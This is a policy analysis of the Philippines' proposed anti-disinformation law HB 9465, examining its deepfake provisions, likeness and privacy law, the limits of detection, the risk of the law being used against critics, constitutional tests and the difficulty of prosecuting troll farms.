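That is a fair reply to someone who thinks the government should never regulate platforms, but Representative Antonio Tinio's objection was narrower. He opposed the bill, but said that if Congress wanted regulation, it should choose a body with a "semblance of autonomy" instead of the DICT, whose powers he called excessive. The Philippines already has a model in the Commission on Elections, whose members serve fixed seven-year terms and don't answer to a cabinet secretary. Presidents still appoint them, so a similar body would reduce political influence but not remove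 it. In their reported replies, the sponsors don't explain why the DICT would be the better choice.

No major platform or industry group appears to have responded publicly to HB 9465, although company representatives attended the Senate committee's hearing in February.

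## How would deepfakes be regulated?

HB 9465 would probably punish someone for releasing a deepfake only if they gave no adequate disclosure, knew the clip was deceptive and meant it to cause serious harm. Matibag, by contrast, thought using a person's likeness in AI media violated their privacy, even if it made them look good. Philippine law already gives people some protection of this kind, and several bills would add more.

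### The clause on AI media

Published accounts paraphrase the bill's AI clause and differ on whether failing to disclose would be a crime by itself. In Manila Bulletin's account of the second reading, the offence covers AI-made or altered media released "without adequate disclosure and with actual knowledge of their deceptive character", and also requires specific intent to cause public harm or threaten national security. The Rappler analysis that MEXC republished describes a ban on manipulated media spread "without adequate disclosure, or created to cause harm". Under the second version, someone who posted a harmless AI picture without labelling it could face six years in prison.

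The "and" version is much more likely to be right. Bulatlat also links undisclosed media to an intent to cause public harm or a threat to national security, which fits Suan's assurances about a high threshold. Rappler's version is one line in a list of highlights. Manila Bulletin's report on the final vote uses a looser phrase, "intended to mislead the public", which would cover a harmless prank, but Manila Bulletin's earlier report describes the same text in more detail.

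If the AI clause requires intent to harm, it adds little to the main offence. A deepfake is usually false information, which the main offence already covers. The main offence would also often be easier to prove, because it includes people who are reckless about the truth, while the AI clause seems to require actual knowledge. The AI clause might help when the underlying claim is true, for example if someone faked footage of a real but unrecorded meeting to start a riot.

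None of the accounts defines "adequate disclosure". A caption reading "made with AI" might be adequate on the original post, but it disappears when someone downloads the video and uploads it elsewhere. A watermark lasts longer, though anyone can crop it out. The bill would need to state whether the person who first released the video is still protected once the disclosure is gone.

### Likeness as privacy

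Matibag said that AI media of this kind "somehow also violates your privacy from my point of view". Manila Bulletin paraphrased him as saying this was true whether the portrayal was flattering or damaging. A law based on that idea would depend on whether the person was recognisable and had consented. A label telling viewers that the media was AI-generated would not be a defence, because the subject still wouldn't have consented. Matibag didn't say whether the law should make such media a crime, or give people a right to sue or to have the material removed.

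Ramirez (2026), in *Using real person's face, likeness in AI media is illegal*, reports that the National Privacy Commission considers it already illegal to generate photos or videos with AI using another person's face. The commission enforces the Data Privacy Act of 2012, under which unauthorised processing of personal information can bring one to three years in prison and a fine of 500,000 to 2 million pesos.

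The commission's statement is too broad as a general rule, though. The act exempts processing for journalistic, artistic and literary purposes, and it doesn't treat people handling data for personal or household affairs as data controllers. A teenager who puts a friend's face on a video for the family chat is probably not committing a crime. The commission's view remains only a regulator's interpretation until courts decide how far the exemptions protect political videos.

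The Intellectual Property Code offers narrower protection. Section 169.1(a) bars using a person's name, likeness or voice without permission to advertise goods, services or other commercial activity, according to Rosales, a specialist quoted in Asia IP's *Bill in Philippines urges people to register their likeness as trademarks*. That covers a fake product endorsement but probably not a fake political one.

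### Testing the two approaches

In April 2024, an audio clip circulated in which President Marcos appeared to order the armed forces to act against a foreign country. The Presidential Communications Office said the voice was a deepfake and that Marcos had given no such order. Philippine and Chinese ships were confronting each other at the time, so the clip could have been dangerous if a commander had believed it.

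HB 9465 would cover a fake military order like this if the person who released it wanted to provoke a clash. Someone who only wanted views could argue that they had no such intent. Prosecutors might then turn to the offence of impersonating a real person to spread disinformation, which may not require specific intent. A law against using someone's likeness without consent would be easier to apply, because Marcos obviously hadn't consented. But it would treat the clip as a wrong against him, even though the people in danger were soldiers and civilians.

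A later deepfake of Marcos led to a Senate inquiry into Meta's handling of a Facebook post that targeted him. The Senate committee held a hearing on 11 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which lists the inquiry as under deliberation and gives no outcome.

HB 9465 would not cover a flattering campaign deepfake, because its makers want the candidate to win and don't intend concrete harm. Suppose the governor from the typhoon example runs for re-election and a video shows her carrying a child through floodwater, which she never did. If her own staff made the video, a likeness law wouldn't apply either, because she agreed to it. If an admirer made it without asking her, the likeness law would apply, but she would have little reason to complain.

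Voters would be deceived in both cases. Requiring labels on AI material in campaigns, without proof of harm, would deal with this better than either approach. Comelec's rules for the 2025 elections required campaigns to disclose their use of AI. A likeness law would help if the video also showed a film star praising the governor without the star's permission, but it wouldn't cover the invented passers-by in the 2025 street interviews, because they have no real likeness to protect.

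HB 9465 would allow a labelled parody, since it protects satire and "expressions clearly identified as humor or creative content". Under Matibag's approach the same parody could be illegal, because few politicians would consent to it. He may well have intended an exception for satire, but none appears in his reported remarks. Without one, a senator could demand the removal of a deepfake of himself singing in a bathtub, even if nobody thought it was real.

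Even a labelling rule can burden parody. California passed a law on election deepfakes in 2024 after Christopher Kohls posted an AI parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October, finding that the required label would fill the whole screen of his video, and struck the law down in August 2025. American rulings don't bind Philippine courts, but the country's Supreme Court often draws on them in free speech cases.

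A scam advertisement with a celebrity's face is already illegal. If 60 people each lose 50,000 pesos to a fake investment scheme, the organiser has committed estafa and probably identity theft. HB 9465 might also apply, because Human Rights Watch lists "substantial and measurable economic harm" among its examples of public harm, and the scammer intends the victims to lose money. A court would have to decide whether a total loss of 3 million pesos is substantial.

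A likeness law would let a celebrity act against a deepfake advertisement before anyone had lost money. Investigators also have an advantage they lack with paid influencers, because the platform sold the advertisement and should have a record of who paid, although scammers often use stolen cards.

### Sexual deepfakes

The best argument for a likeness law is non-consensual deepfake pornography, which has little to do with politics. In *Regulating Risk*, the Foundation for Media Alternatives, a Philippine digital rights group, cites a 2019 estimate that over 90% of deepfake videos online were non-consensual pornography, and research that found 99% of the victims were women. The 2019 figure predates today's video generators, so the proportion may have changed.

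A sexual deepfake of a private person doesn't usually threaten national security or cause the public harm that HB 9465 requires. A label doesn't help the victim much either, because viewers who know the video is fake still see the victim in it. Deepfake pornographers had targeted the actress Angel Aquino, who told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that "it was dehumanizing", according to another article that MEXC republished.

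The same article says amendments to the Safe Spaces Act, the law on sexual harassment, passed in January 2025 and addressed AI-based sexual abuse. It is unclear from the article whether both chambers approved them. If only one did, the amendments lapsed when that Congress ended in mid-2025.

### Bills in the Philippines and the United States

MEXC lists eleven House bills and two Senate bills on deepfakes in the 20th Congress. The list omits at least one other, which was introduced on 23 July 2025 to regulate the use of people's digital identities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Identity and Likeness Protection Council Bill, 2025 (HB 2504)*.

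House Bill 3214, by Representative Brian Raymund Yamsuan, is close to what Matibag described. It would give every Filipino an inherent right to their face, body and voice, with no need to register them, according to Manila Bulletin's *Solon eyes law to protect Pinoys from deepfake scams* (2025). Another proposal encourages people to register their likeness as a trademark. Rosales pointed out that a trademark protects against promotional use but typically not against libel, misinformation or hoax calls. Registration would also be more useful to a film star than to a schoolgirl whose classmates have made a fake nude of her.

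House Bill 250 is closer to HB 9465 because it focuses on malicious use. The *Deepfake Accountability and Transparency Act*, by Mercado-Revilla, Revilla and Revilla, combines transparency rules with penalties for harmful deepfakes. In the Senate, Bill 758 would let victims have material taken down and seek compensation, and the Foundation for Media Alternatives praises it for making consent central. Padilla introduced Senate Bill 1714, the Digital Likeness and Deepfake Regulation Act, in January 2026, and the foundation lists it as pending in committee. No report of a floor vote on any of these bills was found.

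HB 9465 is therefore much further along than any bill that would protect a person's likeness. The two kinds of bill don't conflict, so Congress could pass both. But legislators who believe HB 9465 has dealt with deepfakes may feel less urgency about the likeness bills, even though HB 9465 doesn't cover most of the people shown in sexual deepfakes.

A likeness bill has advanced further in the United States. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal property right in their voice and visual likeness, which they could license to others. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* counts the 2026 version as the bill's fourth appearance in about three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill would require platforms to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not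 licensed. It still needed to pass the full Senate and the House, and it will lapse if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The 2025 text excluded news, commentary, satire and parody, and Matibag's idea would need the same exceptions. A property right makes most sense for performers, who may want to sell the use of their voices. Victims of sexual deepfakes want the material removed, and the United States already has a separate law for them, the Take It Down Act. Signed in May 2025, it makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

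A 48-hour rule is easier to justify for such images than for the political posts that one Philippine Senate proposal would cover. The person depicted can say whether she consented, while a dispute over relief goods or a president's health may take weeks to settle.

### Labels and detection

Disclosure rules work only if the label reaches the viewer. Some AI companies attach provenance data, a signed record of how a file was made. The best-known standard is Content Credentials. The data can survive ordinary copying, but a screenshot or screen recording doesn't include it, and many downloadable models never add it.

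Platforms often fail to show this information even when it exists. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video carrying Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube indicated that it wasn't real, and it did so in the video's description. The publication Indicator tested 516 AI-generated posts on several platforms that year and found correct labels on only about 30%. Partial labelling could mislead people if they come to assume that unlabelled videos are genuine.

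Detection software doesn't depend on the maker's cooperation, but laboratory results can exaggerate how well it works. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark published in March 2025, tested detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of telling real from fake, the leading open-source models scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Generators and detectors have both changed since, so these figures don't show how well current detectors catch current fakes.

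Even a good detector would make many mistakes if the DICT or a platform used it to screen everything. Suppose people upload 100,000 political videos in a week, 1,000 of them deepfakes, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of both real and fake videos. It would catch 950 deepfakes but also flag 4,950 of the 99,000 real videos, so about five in six flagged videos would be real. The software could still help an analyst decide what to examine, but a flag alone would be a poor reason to delete a video or arrest someone.

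### Proving who made a file

A detector can't identify who made a deepfake. HB 9465 seems to punish releasing a deepfake, so prosecutors might not need to identify its maker. But they would have to show that the person who released it knew it was deceptive. Proof that the same person made it would establish that knowledge. Without that proof, the accused can claim to have received it in a group chat and believed it.

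Investigators would look for the earliest copy of a deepfake, because platforms compress videos and often remove their metadata. They would need a warrant to learn who registered the account that posted it and which IP addresses the account used. The Cybercrime Prevention Act requires service providers to keep traffic data and subscriber information for at least six months, so these records may already be deleted if someone complains about a campaign video a year after the election.

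Those records lead at best to a phone or an internet connection, which several people may share. To link one of them to the clip's creation, the NBI would want the voice samples, drafts and project files on a suspect's computer, or the records of the AI service that produced the clip. If the maker of a fake presidential order ran a downloaded model on a laptop, the best evidence would be on that laptop, and investigators would have to identify a suspect some other way before they could ask a judge for a warrant to search it.

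## Could the law be used against critics?

Prosecutors would find it hard to convict an honest critic under HB 9465, because they would have to prove intent to cause serious harm. Accusing one would be much easier, and even a failed case can take years of a journalist's or activist's life. The sponsors answer that people can misuse any law.

Many of the objectors have a stake in the outcome, but their objections may still be right. The newsrooms' statement of 23 July, which Bulatlat published as *Getting the solution right* (2026), first listed 55 organisations. By August, Cepeda put the number at 67 newsrooms, though the early list also includes press clubs, media councils and a journalism college. Rappler, VERA Files, Bulatlat and CMFR all signed, and much of what the public knows about the bill comes from their reporting.

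### Who decides what is false?

The statement argues that the government can't be the final authority on whether speech about its own actions is true. CMFR reports a similar warning from the IBON Foundation, which fears for independent analysis of the economy.

Suan answers that a false statement alone would not be a crime without a guilty state of mind and a link to serious harm. A judge would make the final decision, and prosecutors would have to prove the statement false beyond reasonable doubt, as they already do in perjury cases. The claim that the state would be the "sole arbiter" of truth is therefore exaggerated.

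But NBI agents and government prosecutors choose which claims to treat as false long before a trial, and the government often holds the best evidence. In the case over President Marcos's health, officials said the CT scan was fabricated. If someone leaked a genuine scan, the accused would have no access to the hospital records that could prove it was real. The prosecution would still have to prove its case, but a defendant without those records would be in a weak position.

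Josalee Deinla of the National Union of Peoples' Lawyers sees a double standard in the bill. She told CIVICUS that Section 16 requires government agencies to correct misleading public statements within a reasonable time, with no penalty if they don't, while individuals can be imprisoned under Section 9. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because a citizen's honest mistake isn't a crime under the bill either, and an official who lied to cause serious harm would apparently commit the same offence as anyone else. Her objection is stronger in practice, because the Department of Justice would have to prosecute officials of its own government.

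### "Public harm" and "national security"

Human Rights Watch objects that the definition of public harm includes obstructing essential government functions, which officials could use against criticism of police operations, for example. During the floor debate, Representative Renee Co, one of the left-wing Makabayan lawmakers, described a hypothetical case in which protesters demand an official's resignation over corruption, he can't get into his office, and he later says the corruption claims were false. Co asked whether the bill's national security provision would cover this and warned that it could criminalise protest, according to the Rappler analysis on MEXC.

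Manila Bulletin reports that Suan replied that the bill's threshold was "deliberately high" because freedom was too important to burden with vague standards. The threshold is high mainly because the bill requires specific intent to cause harm.

His reply is convincing for ordinary critics but less so for Co's protesters. Suppose an organiser posts that a mayor stole 5 million pesos of typhoon relief money and urges people to block city hall on Monday. Three hundred people come, and the building closes for the day. The organiser intended to obstruct a public service, so the intent requirement, which protects most critics, would hardly protect her.

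She would have to argue that the claim was true or that she believed it. A prosecutor might call her reckless for ignoring the mayor's denial, though a politician's denial is poor proof that she doubted her own claim. The bill also protects "legitimate political organizing", but the prosecutor could argue that a blockade isn't legitimate. Congress could fix much of this by stating that a peaceful protest doesn't count as obstruction.

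"National security" is a looser term, and published accounts of the bill don't define it. Representative Antonio Tinio, another Makabayan member, noted that the military, the defence secretary and the government's anti-communist task force already call activists terrorists who spread fake news. The same officials would be natural witnesses if a court had to decide whether an activist's post threatened national security.

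Human Rights Watch and Deinla also worry about the foreign influence offence in Section 4(d), which covers people acting "in coordination with" a foreign state. Many Philippine civil society groups meet diplomats or receive foreign grants. Briefing an embassy on police killings would not by itself be an offence under this section, because the group would also have to spread disinformation that seriously threatened national security. But if one of the group's figures were wrong, its foreign ties could make an honest error look like part of an influence operation.

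### Punishment before a verdict

Deinla argues that the law could silence people without convicting anyone, because an accused person faces arrest, legal costs, disrupted work and stigma long before a court decides. She says most of the safeguards would help only after an investigation had begun. Bulatlat reports that the Council for People's Development and Governance makes the same argument about the threat of 12 years in prison. Tinio warned of a chilling effect, in which people would censor themselves to avoid the risk.

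Antonino Roman III, one of the sponsors, replied that this was true of every law, because nothing stops anyone from filing a frivolous case. Suan went further, saying that distrust of the government would defeat every statute and was "an argument against governance itself". This is a serious reply, because police can plant drugs on an innocent person or frame a business rival for fraud, yet few people conclude that drug trafficking and fraud should be legal. The usual answer is to punish the abuse and rely on the courts.

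The reply rebuts objections based on a general distrust of government, but some laws are easier to abuse than others. A murder case normally starts with a death, whereas a case under HB 9465 could start with a post, an official denial and a theory about the author's intent. Almost every critic of the government has written something that an official has denied, so Congress can reasonably hold such a law to a stricter standard than a murder statute.

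Online libel cases are the best available evidence of how a speech offence works in practice. Rappler obtained Department of Justice figures on the cases that authorities recorded between the passage of the cybercrime law in 2012 and May 2022.

| Status of online libel cases, May 2022 | Number |
|---|---|
| Pending in court | 1,317 |
| Pending before prosecutors | 1,240 |
| Dismissed | 1,131 |
| Withdrawn | 44 |
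| Resolved by prosecutors | 22 |
| Convictions | 12 |
| Acquittals | 4 |
| Total | 3,770 |

About two thirds of the cases were still pending, and authorities had dismissed 94 cases for every conviction. The dismissals partly support the sponsors by showing that the system rejects many weak cases. But prosecutors had already approved the 1,317 cases in court, and courts had reached only 16 verdicts in almost ten years.

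Online libel cases have kept increasing. Police data in Daily Tribune's *Online libel cases rising, PNP warns* (2026) show 276 cases filed with prosecutors and 32 arrests between 1 January and 15 May 2026. No comparable breakdown of recent verdicts has come to light. Since 2024, Department of Justice rules have required prosecutors to go to court only if they are reasonably certain of a conviction, so the older figures may overstate how many weak cases would now reach a judge.

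Most of these cases probably have nothing to do with the press. VERA Files (2023) compiled 45 cases against more than 90 journalists from 2007 to 2022, of which 34 involved online libel. That is about 1% of the Department of Justice's total, although the list relies on news reports and may miss cases. Current or former officials filed most of the cases against journalists (32 of the 45, or 71%).

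Alfonso Cusi, then energy secretary, sued seven news organisations in December 2021 over reports about the sale of a stake in a gas field. He withdrew the complaints in June 2022. A regional police chief's complaint against two journalists at Northern Dispatch, a small news site, lasted from October 2020 until a court dismissed it in May 2022. A city official in Cagayan de Oro filed complaints against the broadcaster Menzie Montes over a report on late scholarship payments. Prosecutors dismissed them in June 2026, according to INQUIRER.net's *Prosecutors junk cyber libel, data privacy raps vs CDO journalist* (2026).

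Courts can also apply a law more broadly than people expect. Maria Ressa, Rappler's chief executive and a Nobel peace laureate, was convicted of online libel over an article published before the offence existed. Rappler had corrected a typo in the article in 2014, and the courts treated the corrected version as a new publication.

One early case is closer to what HB 9465 would punish. In March 2020, police filed complaints against a town mayor and two reporters, Mario Batuigas and Amor Virata, over allegedly false reports of a COVID-19 case. The reporters faced up to two months in prison, compared with at least six years under the new bill.

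HB 9465 would probably produce fewer cases than online libel does, because the new offence requires harm to the public. Anyone with a damaged reputation can complain of libel, so libel cases include quarrels between neighbours and former spouses. Without these private disputes, though, the government would have an interest in a larger share of the cases.

### The terrorism cases

Justin Daduya of the Sigla Research Center told Cepeda that the Anti-Terrorism Act of 2020 also had a demanding test of intent, and that authorities had since used it to prosecute government critics. Cristina Palabay, Karapatan's secretary general, also compares the proposed law to the act, arguing that both rely on vague definitions.

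The best-known conviction came under a different law. Police arrested the journalist Frenchie Mae Cumpio in Tacloban in February 2020, before the Anti-Terrorism Act passed. In January 2026, a court found her and Marielle Domequil, a church worker, guilty of financing terrorism by providing money and supplies to communist rebels. Eco (2026) reports in Deutsche Welle's *Are terror laws being used to silence critics?* that the sentence was 12 to 18 years and that Cumpio had spent nearly six years in detention. According to Bulatlat's *Media community faces killings, weaponization of laws under Marcos Jr* (2026), the court acquitted Cumpio of other charges, and she denies the financing charge and is appealing.

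Her lawyer says the prosecution offered no documents or photographs, only witnesses, whom the defence considers military assets. The trial judge believed the witnesses. Human Rights Watch says many terrorism-financing cases rest on flimsy evidence from potentially compromised witnesses.

The Department of Justice counted 5,557 terrorism-financing cases filed between 2020 and 2024, after years with very few. The Philippines was then trying to get off the "grey list" of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that monitors how countries fight money laundering and terrorism financing. Deinla believes the government filed more cases to show it was complying. The figure doesn't show how many of the accused were journalists or activists, or how many were convicted. There appears to be no public total for prosecutions under the Anti-Terrorism Act itself.

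Cumpio's case is therefore weak evidence about the effects of vague wording, because the dispute over her guilt is mostly about whether the witnesses told the truth. It is more relevant to HB 9465's main safeguard, the requirement that the accused knew the content was false. A former employee could meet that requirement by testifying that an editor had privately admitted a story was false. If that witness were lying, a narrower definition of public harm would not necessarily protect the editor.

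### Exemptions and heavier penalties

The bill's exemptions cover journalism, investigative reporting and editorial judgment. Critics told Cepeda that these would protect people with press accreditation and leave many others vulnerable. Karol Ilagan, who chairs the journalism department at the University of the Philippines Diliman, objected that free expression is a universal right and that exemptions can't guarantee it.

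The published wording exempts kinds of speech, including anyone's political opinions and criticism of officials, so protection isn't limited to accredited journalists. Suan said freedom of expression protects dissent, satire "and even unpopular views", according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Lawmakers raise red flag*. The exemption for merely sharing a post also protects ordinary users.

In practice, though, a reporter could use the exemptions more easily than an ordinary citizen. Suppose a newspaper and a market vendor both wrongly report that the governor's relief packs contain expired rice. The newspaper has interview notes, an editor who approved the story and a regular place to print corrections, while the vendor has a photograph and something a neighbour told her. Neither is guilty if they honestly believed the claim, but the newspaper can prove its good faith more easily and is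 more likely to have a lawyer.

Carlo Nazareno of Democracy.net.ph has nearly the opposite worry. CMFR reports that he calls the heavier penalty for media personalities a "sword of Damocles" over journalists. HB 9465 probably doesn't contain such a penalty, but Manila Bulletin reports that House Bill 3799, filed by the brothers Rufus and Maximo Rodriguez, does.

There is an argument for this, because a lie from someone with a large and trusting audience can do more damage. But then the penalty should depend on the size of the audience or the harm. If the Rodriguez bill's threshold of 50,000 followers applied only to influencers, a village reporter with 300 readers could face a heavier sentence than a video blogger with 49,000 followers. Anyone could also threaten the reporter with the full 12-year sentence to get a story withdrawn.

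No sponsor appears to have answered Nazareno directly, but Sandro Marcos did respond to journalists more generally. He said that he saw the media as a check on officials and that their concerns were valid, as GMA News' *Sandro Marcos* reports. He wanted journalists to help add any missing safeguards, either in the Senate version or when legislators amended the bill. He thereby accepted that the House text might need changes, but this was only an invitation, and the Senate would have to act on it.

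### The dispute over the NBI

A new speech offence would be less worrying if people trusted the agency enforcing it. On 4 May 2026, Matibag denied that the NBI was a political tool. He said it had carried out 182 successful operations since his appointment, and that the only known government critics targeted were Jay Sonza and the family of former congressman Mike Defensor. NBI agents had raided a karaoke bar linked to the family. Matibag invited people to check the list, Manila Bulletin reports.

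Two of the 182 arrests is about 1%, which shows that most of the bureau's work has nothing to do with politics, but not that it treats political cases fairly. An agency could arrest 180 scammers impartially and still choose its two political targets for the wrong reasons. A better test would compare how the bureau handled similar allegations against the president's supporters and his opponents. The count also leaves out people the bureau investigated or charged but did not arrest, including other defendants in the cases over Marcos's health.

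By 8 May, the NBI had also arrested Franco Mabanta, founder of Peanut Gallery Media Network, and four others. Former House speaker Martin Romualdez, the president's cousin, accused them of demanding up to 350 million pesos to withhold a video linking him to corruption. The bureau planned to summon CJ Hirro, one of the network's anchors. In The Manila Times' *NBI move vs anchor of controversial social media firm an attack* (2026), Melissa Loja, an international law expert, called the planned summons an attack on press freedom and accused Matibag of "weaponizing the NBI to silence critics of Marcos".

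Matibag said Romualdez's complaint named Hirro and referred to a video clip in which Hirro appeared. If the allegation is true, the case is about extortion, which would be a crime even if the documentary were entirely accurate. Loja is right that investigators should avoid the documentary's content as far as possible, but they may need to examine it to establish what Romualdez was supposedly paying to suppress. A court should settle her doubts about the entrapment operation, including those about the missing security camera footage.

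In May, the bureau also signed an agreement with the Presidential Task Force on Media Security to build cases over attacks on the press, Bulatlat reports. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Matibag's NBI is biased. It includes a few prominent cases against the president's critics and no reported case against a pro-government troll operation. But much pro-government trolling consists of praise, which is legal, and that may partly explain the difference.

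The risk also depends on who leads the NBI after Matibag. The president appoints the director, and Matibag served in Duterte's cabinet. Administration legislators who trust the bureau now may trust it less after the 2028 election, when a political opponent could choose its director.

### The legal tests

The Philippines ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1986. Under Article 19, a government may restrict speech only through a sufficiently clear law, for a legitimate aim such as public order, and by means that are necessary and proportionate. Human Rights Watch concludes that HB 9465 falls far short of this standard because its offences are vague and its prison terms are long.

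Protecting people from a fake evacuation order is clearly a legitimate aim under this test, but the bill does less well on clarity. The words "material" and "concrete" help, but the list of public harms is open-ended and national security apparently has no definition. Deinla adds that "disinformation" and "false information" overlap, so an accused person might not know which definition applied. Published accounts of the definitions also differ. Deinla says recklessness is enough for disinformation, but according to Bulatlat's summary, the bill requires knowledge.

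It is harder to show that a new law is necessary. The newsrooms point out in their statement that existing laws already cover fraud, identity theft, libel and election offences. Deinla asks why speakers should face prison if labels, corrections and limits on a post's reach could protect the public. Those measures may be too slow for a fake evacuation order, but Article 154 already covers such an order. The case for HB 9465 would be stronger if it replaced Article 154, which doesn't require an intent to cause harm. No account of the bill mentions repealing that article.

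The penalty is the bill's clearest weakness. The minimum is six years even if nobody believed the post and it caused no harm. Philippine courts can't grant probation when the maximum term of a sentence exceeds six years, so nearly everyone convicted would probably go to prison. Human Rights Watch quotes a UN expert's warning against heavy fines and imprisonment for online content. Such standards carry moral weight but have no automatic effect. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Committee sided with Alexander Adonis, a broadcaster jailed for libel, but Congress has still not passed any bill to decriminalise libel, according to Chambers' *From criminal penalties to civil remedies*.

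The Philippine Supreme Court can strike down a law as void for vagueness or as overbroad. A law is vague if ordinary people have to guess what it prohibits and the police are free to decide whom it covers. It is overbroad if it pursues a proper aim but also restricts a lot of protected speech. The Court normally waits for a prosecution, but when a law restricts speech, it may hear a "facial" challenge before anyone is charged, because people may already be censoring themselves.

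In *Calleja v. Executive Secretary* (2021), the Court heard such a challenge to the Anti-Terrorism Act. The act's definition of terrorism excluded protest and advocacy only if they were "not intended" to cause death, serious physical harm or a serious risk to public safety. The Court struck out that condition, partly because it could require protesters to prove that their intentions were innocent. It upheld most of the rest of the act.

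HB 9465's main offence would probably survive a similar challenge, at least in part, because it requires proof of intent and "reckless disregard" already has a meaning in Philippine libel law. The national security alternative and the open-ended list of harms are more vulnerable to one. So is the ban on "materially assisting" false information, since the Court found the offence of aiding online libel too vague in the Disini ruling. Aiding online libel already had to be willful, but the bill also requires a specific intent to cause serious harm, which might save the ban.

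The Court may also ask whether the speech creates a clear and present danger, as a false tsunami warning on a crowded beach does. The bill's definition of harm covers an "imminent or demonstrable" risk to life, and a demonstrable risk might be months away. The main offence may not require any actual danger, only an intent to cause harm. The Court could interpret these provisions narrowly, but that might take a while. It suspended the Cybercrime Prevention Act within weeks of its passage, then took 16 months to decide which parts were valid.

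## Would a criminal law reach the people who run troll farms?

HB 9465 would probably reach strategists and troll managers more often than the politicians who pay them. The bill covers anyone who finances or directs a false story in order to cause serious harm, but investigators usually find less evidence the further they trace a fake account back towards the client. In the best-documented Philippine case, a senator and reporters had a contract, a cheque and former employees to work from, but the NBI would rarely have that much evidence.

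### From a fake account to the client

In the typhoon example, an operator posts a fake evacuation order that the governor's rival paid for. The NBI suspects a crime, so it can ask a court for warrants, but there are several people between the post and the rival.

| Step | Useful evidence | Who holds it | What can break the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account to operator | Registration details, login times, IP addresses, SIM records | Meta, phone and internet companies | Expired records, internet cafés, SIM cards in other people's names |
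| Operator to manager | Group chats, task lists, wages | The operator, the manager, e-wallet companies | Dummy accounts, deleted chats, cash |
| Manager to strategist | Contracts, invoices, content plans | The firm and its staff | A firm that has already closed |
| Strategist to client | Payments, messages, testimony | Banks, the strategist, the client's staff | Cash, or a friend who pays the bill |

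BusinessWorld's *Meta exec says PHL laws prevent enforcers from quickly addressing cybercrimes* reports that Roy Abrams, Meta's law enforcement manager for the region, told senators several years ago that internet cafés helped offenders stay anonymous. He also said defamation was "one of our trickier issues" when police asked for user data. Private messages are harder to get than registration details because Meta is an American company, and a foreign government normally has to request message content through the US Department of Justice. American officials may refuse to help prosecute speech that US law protects, though a fake evacuation order would be an easier case than a false story about a politician.

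Meta has since agreed to speed up this step for some crimes. MLex's *Philippines, Meta agree to deepen cooperation on child online safety* (2026) dates the agreement to a meeting on 27 August, after deadly school shootings in the Philippines. Matibag attended, according to Pechay in *Meta sharing socmed data to help PH probe threats*. The government's cybercrime centre said Meta would provide data on users behind child sexual abuse and other online abuse once the NBI issued a subpoena, subject to applicable laws. The centre's examples didn't include political trolling. The official summary mentions disinformation as a shared concern but commits Meta only to supporting "lawful requests" for account information, so troll-farm investigators would probably still need a warrant.

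Cong Corrales, a Mindanao journalist red-tagged by anonymous Facebook accounts, spent more than two years on this first step. Meta removed the posts but would not identify the account holders without a legal process. He complained to the National Privacy Commission in May 2023, according to MindaNews' *Red-tagged CDO journalist files complaint vs Facebook* (2023). Global Voices' *A Filipino journalist pushes back against red-tagging and disinformation* (2025) reports that arbitration in July 2025 gave him the identities behind at least 10 of around 30 pages. At least one account led to "a government establishment", which identifies a workplace but doesn't show whether anyone ordered the posts, or who did.

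SIM cards often don't identify the operator either, despite the registration law. The NBI told senators in 2023 that phone companies had accepted a test registration that used a picture of a monkey. Investigators might need to seize the operator's phone to find her manager, and the manager may know the strategist only through a dummy account.

The last payment is the hardest to trace. Philippine law has long kept bank deposits secret except in limited circumstances, such as a court order in a bribery case. The Anti-Money Laundering Council can seek access to accounts connected with listed crimes, but published descriptions of HB 9465 don't mention adding the bill's offences to that list. If the client paid in cash, access to bank records wouldn't help, and prosecutors would need someone to testify.

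Courts can release an accused person from a case to testify for the prosecution if there is no other direct evidence and that person doesn't appear to be the most guilty. This could help prosecutors get an operator to testify against her manager, or a strategist against a client. The lapsed House Bill 11178 would have gone further by protecting people who reported a troll farm as whistleblowers, according to *Bill targets troll farms* (2024). HB 9465 protects whistleblowing as speech, but no account of it mentions protection for operators who report their employers.

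### The InfinitUs case

In April 2025 Senator Francis Tolentino presented a contract between the Chinese embassy and InfinitUs Marketing Solutions, the Makati firm. He also had a copy of a cheque from the embassy. Asia News Network's *Philippine senate inquiry brings up China-funded 'troll farm'* (2025) quotes the contract's promise of "keyboard warriors" for an "issue management project". Manila Bulletin's *Keyboard warriors for hire* puts the payments for them at 930,000 pesos.

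Reporters then traced the operation from the client to the accounts. Reuters' *How China waged an infowar against U.S. interests in the Philippines* (2025) describes progress reports in which InfinitUs recorded its fake profiles' comments for the embassy. Reuters used these reports to find at least ten Facebook accounts, and interviewed two former employees. One profile used a stock photograph labelled "handsome Asian man". Meta removed the accounts after Reuters alerted it. InfinitUs has denied involvement in "illicit digital activity".

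A criminal law would still have been hard to use against this client, because diplomats are immune from prosecution in the country where they serve. The government could expel them, but only people at the firm could realistically go to prison. Tolentino said the keyboard warriors were most likely Filipinos, according to the Daily Tribune's *PR firm behind troll farms?* (2025).

American prosecutors had a similar problem in 2018, when they charged 13 Russians and three companies over the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll farm. The defendants included its financier, Yevgeny Prigozhin. Prosecutors used laws on conspiracy, fraud and identity theft, so they didn't need a troll-farm offence. But none of the 13 stood trial, and in 2020 the prosecutors dropped the charges against two of the companies.

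### Who would go to prison?

CMFR reports that media groups object that HB 9465 could criminalise "small fry" while missing the platforms, algorithms and networks behind large campaigns. But the bill also punishes financing and directing, and a client faces the same sentence as an operator. The objection is therefore wrong about whom the bill covers, though prosecutors could still end up convicting mainly the small fry.

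If the NBI opened 100 cases and succeeded half the time at each of the four steps in the table, it would identify 50 operators, 25 managers, 12 or 13 strategists and about 6 clients. Nobody knows the real rates, and the steps aren't independent, because one set of company records can expose everyone at once. But if investigators begin with accounts, they will nearly always find more operators than clients.

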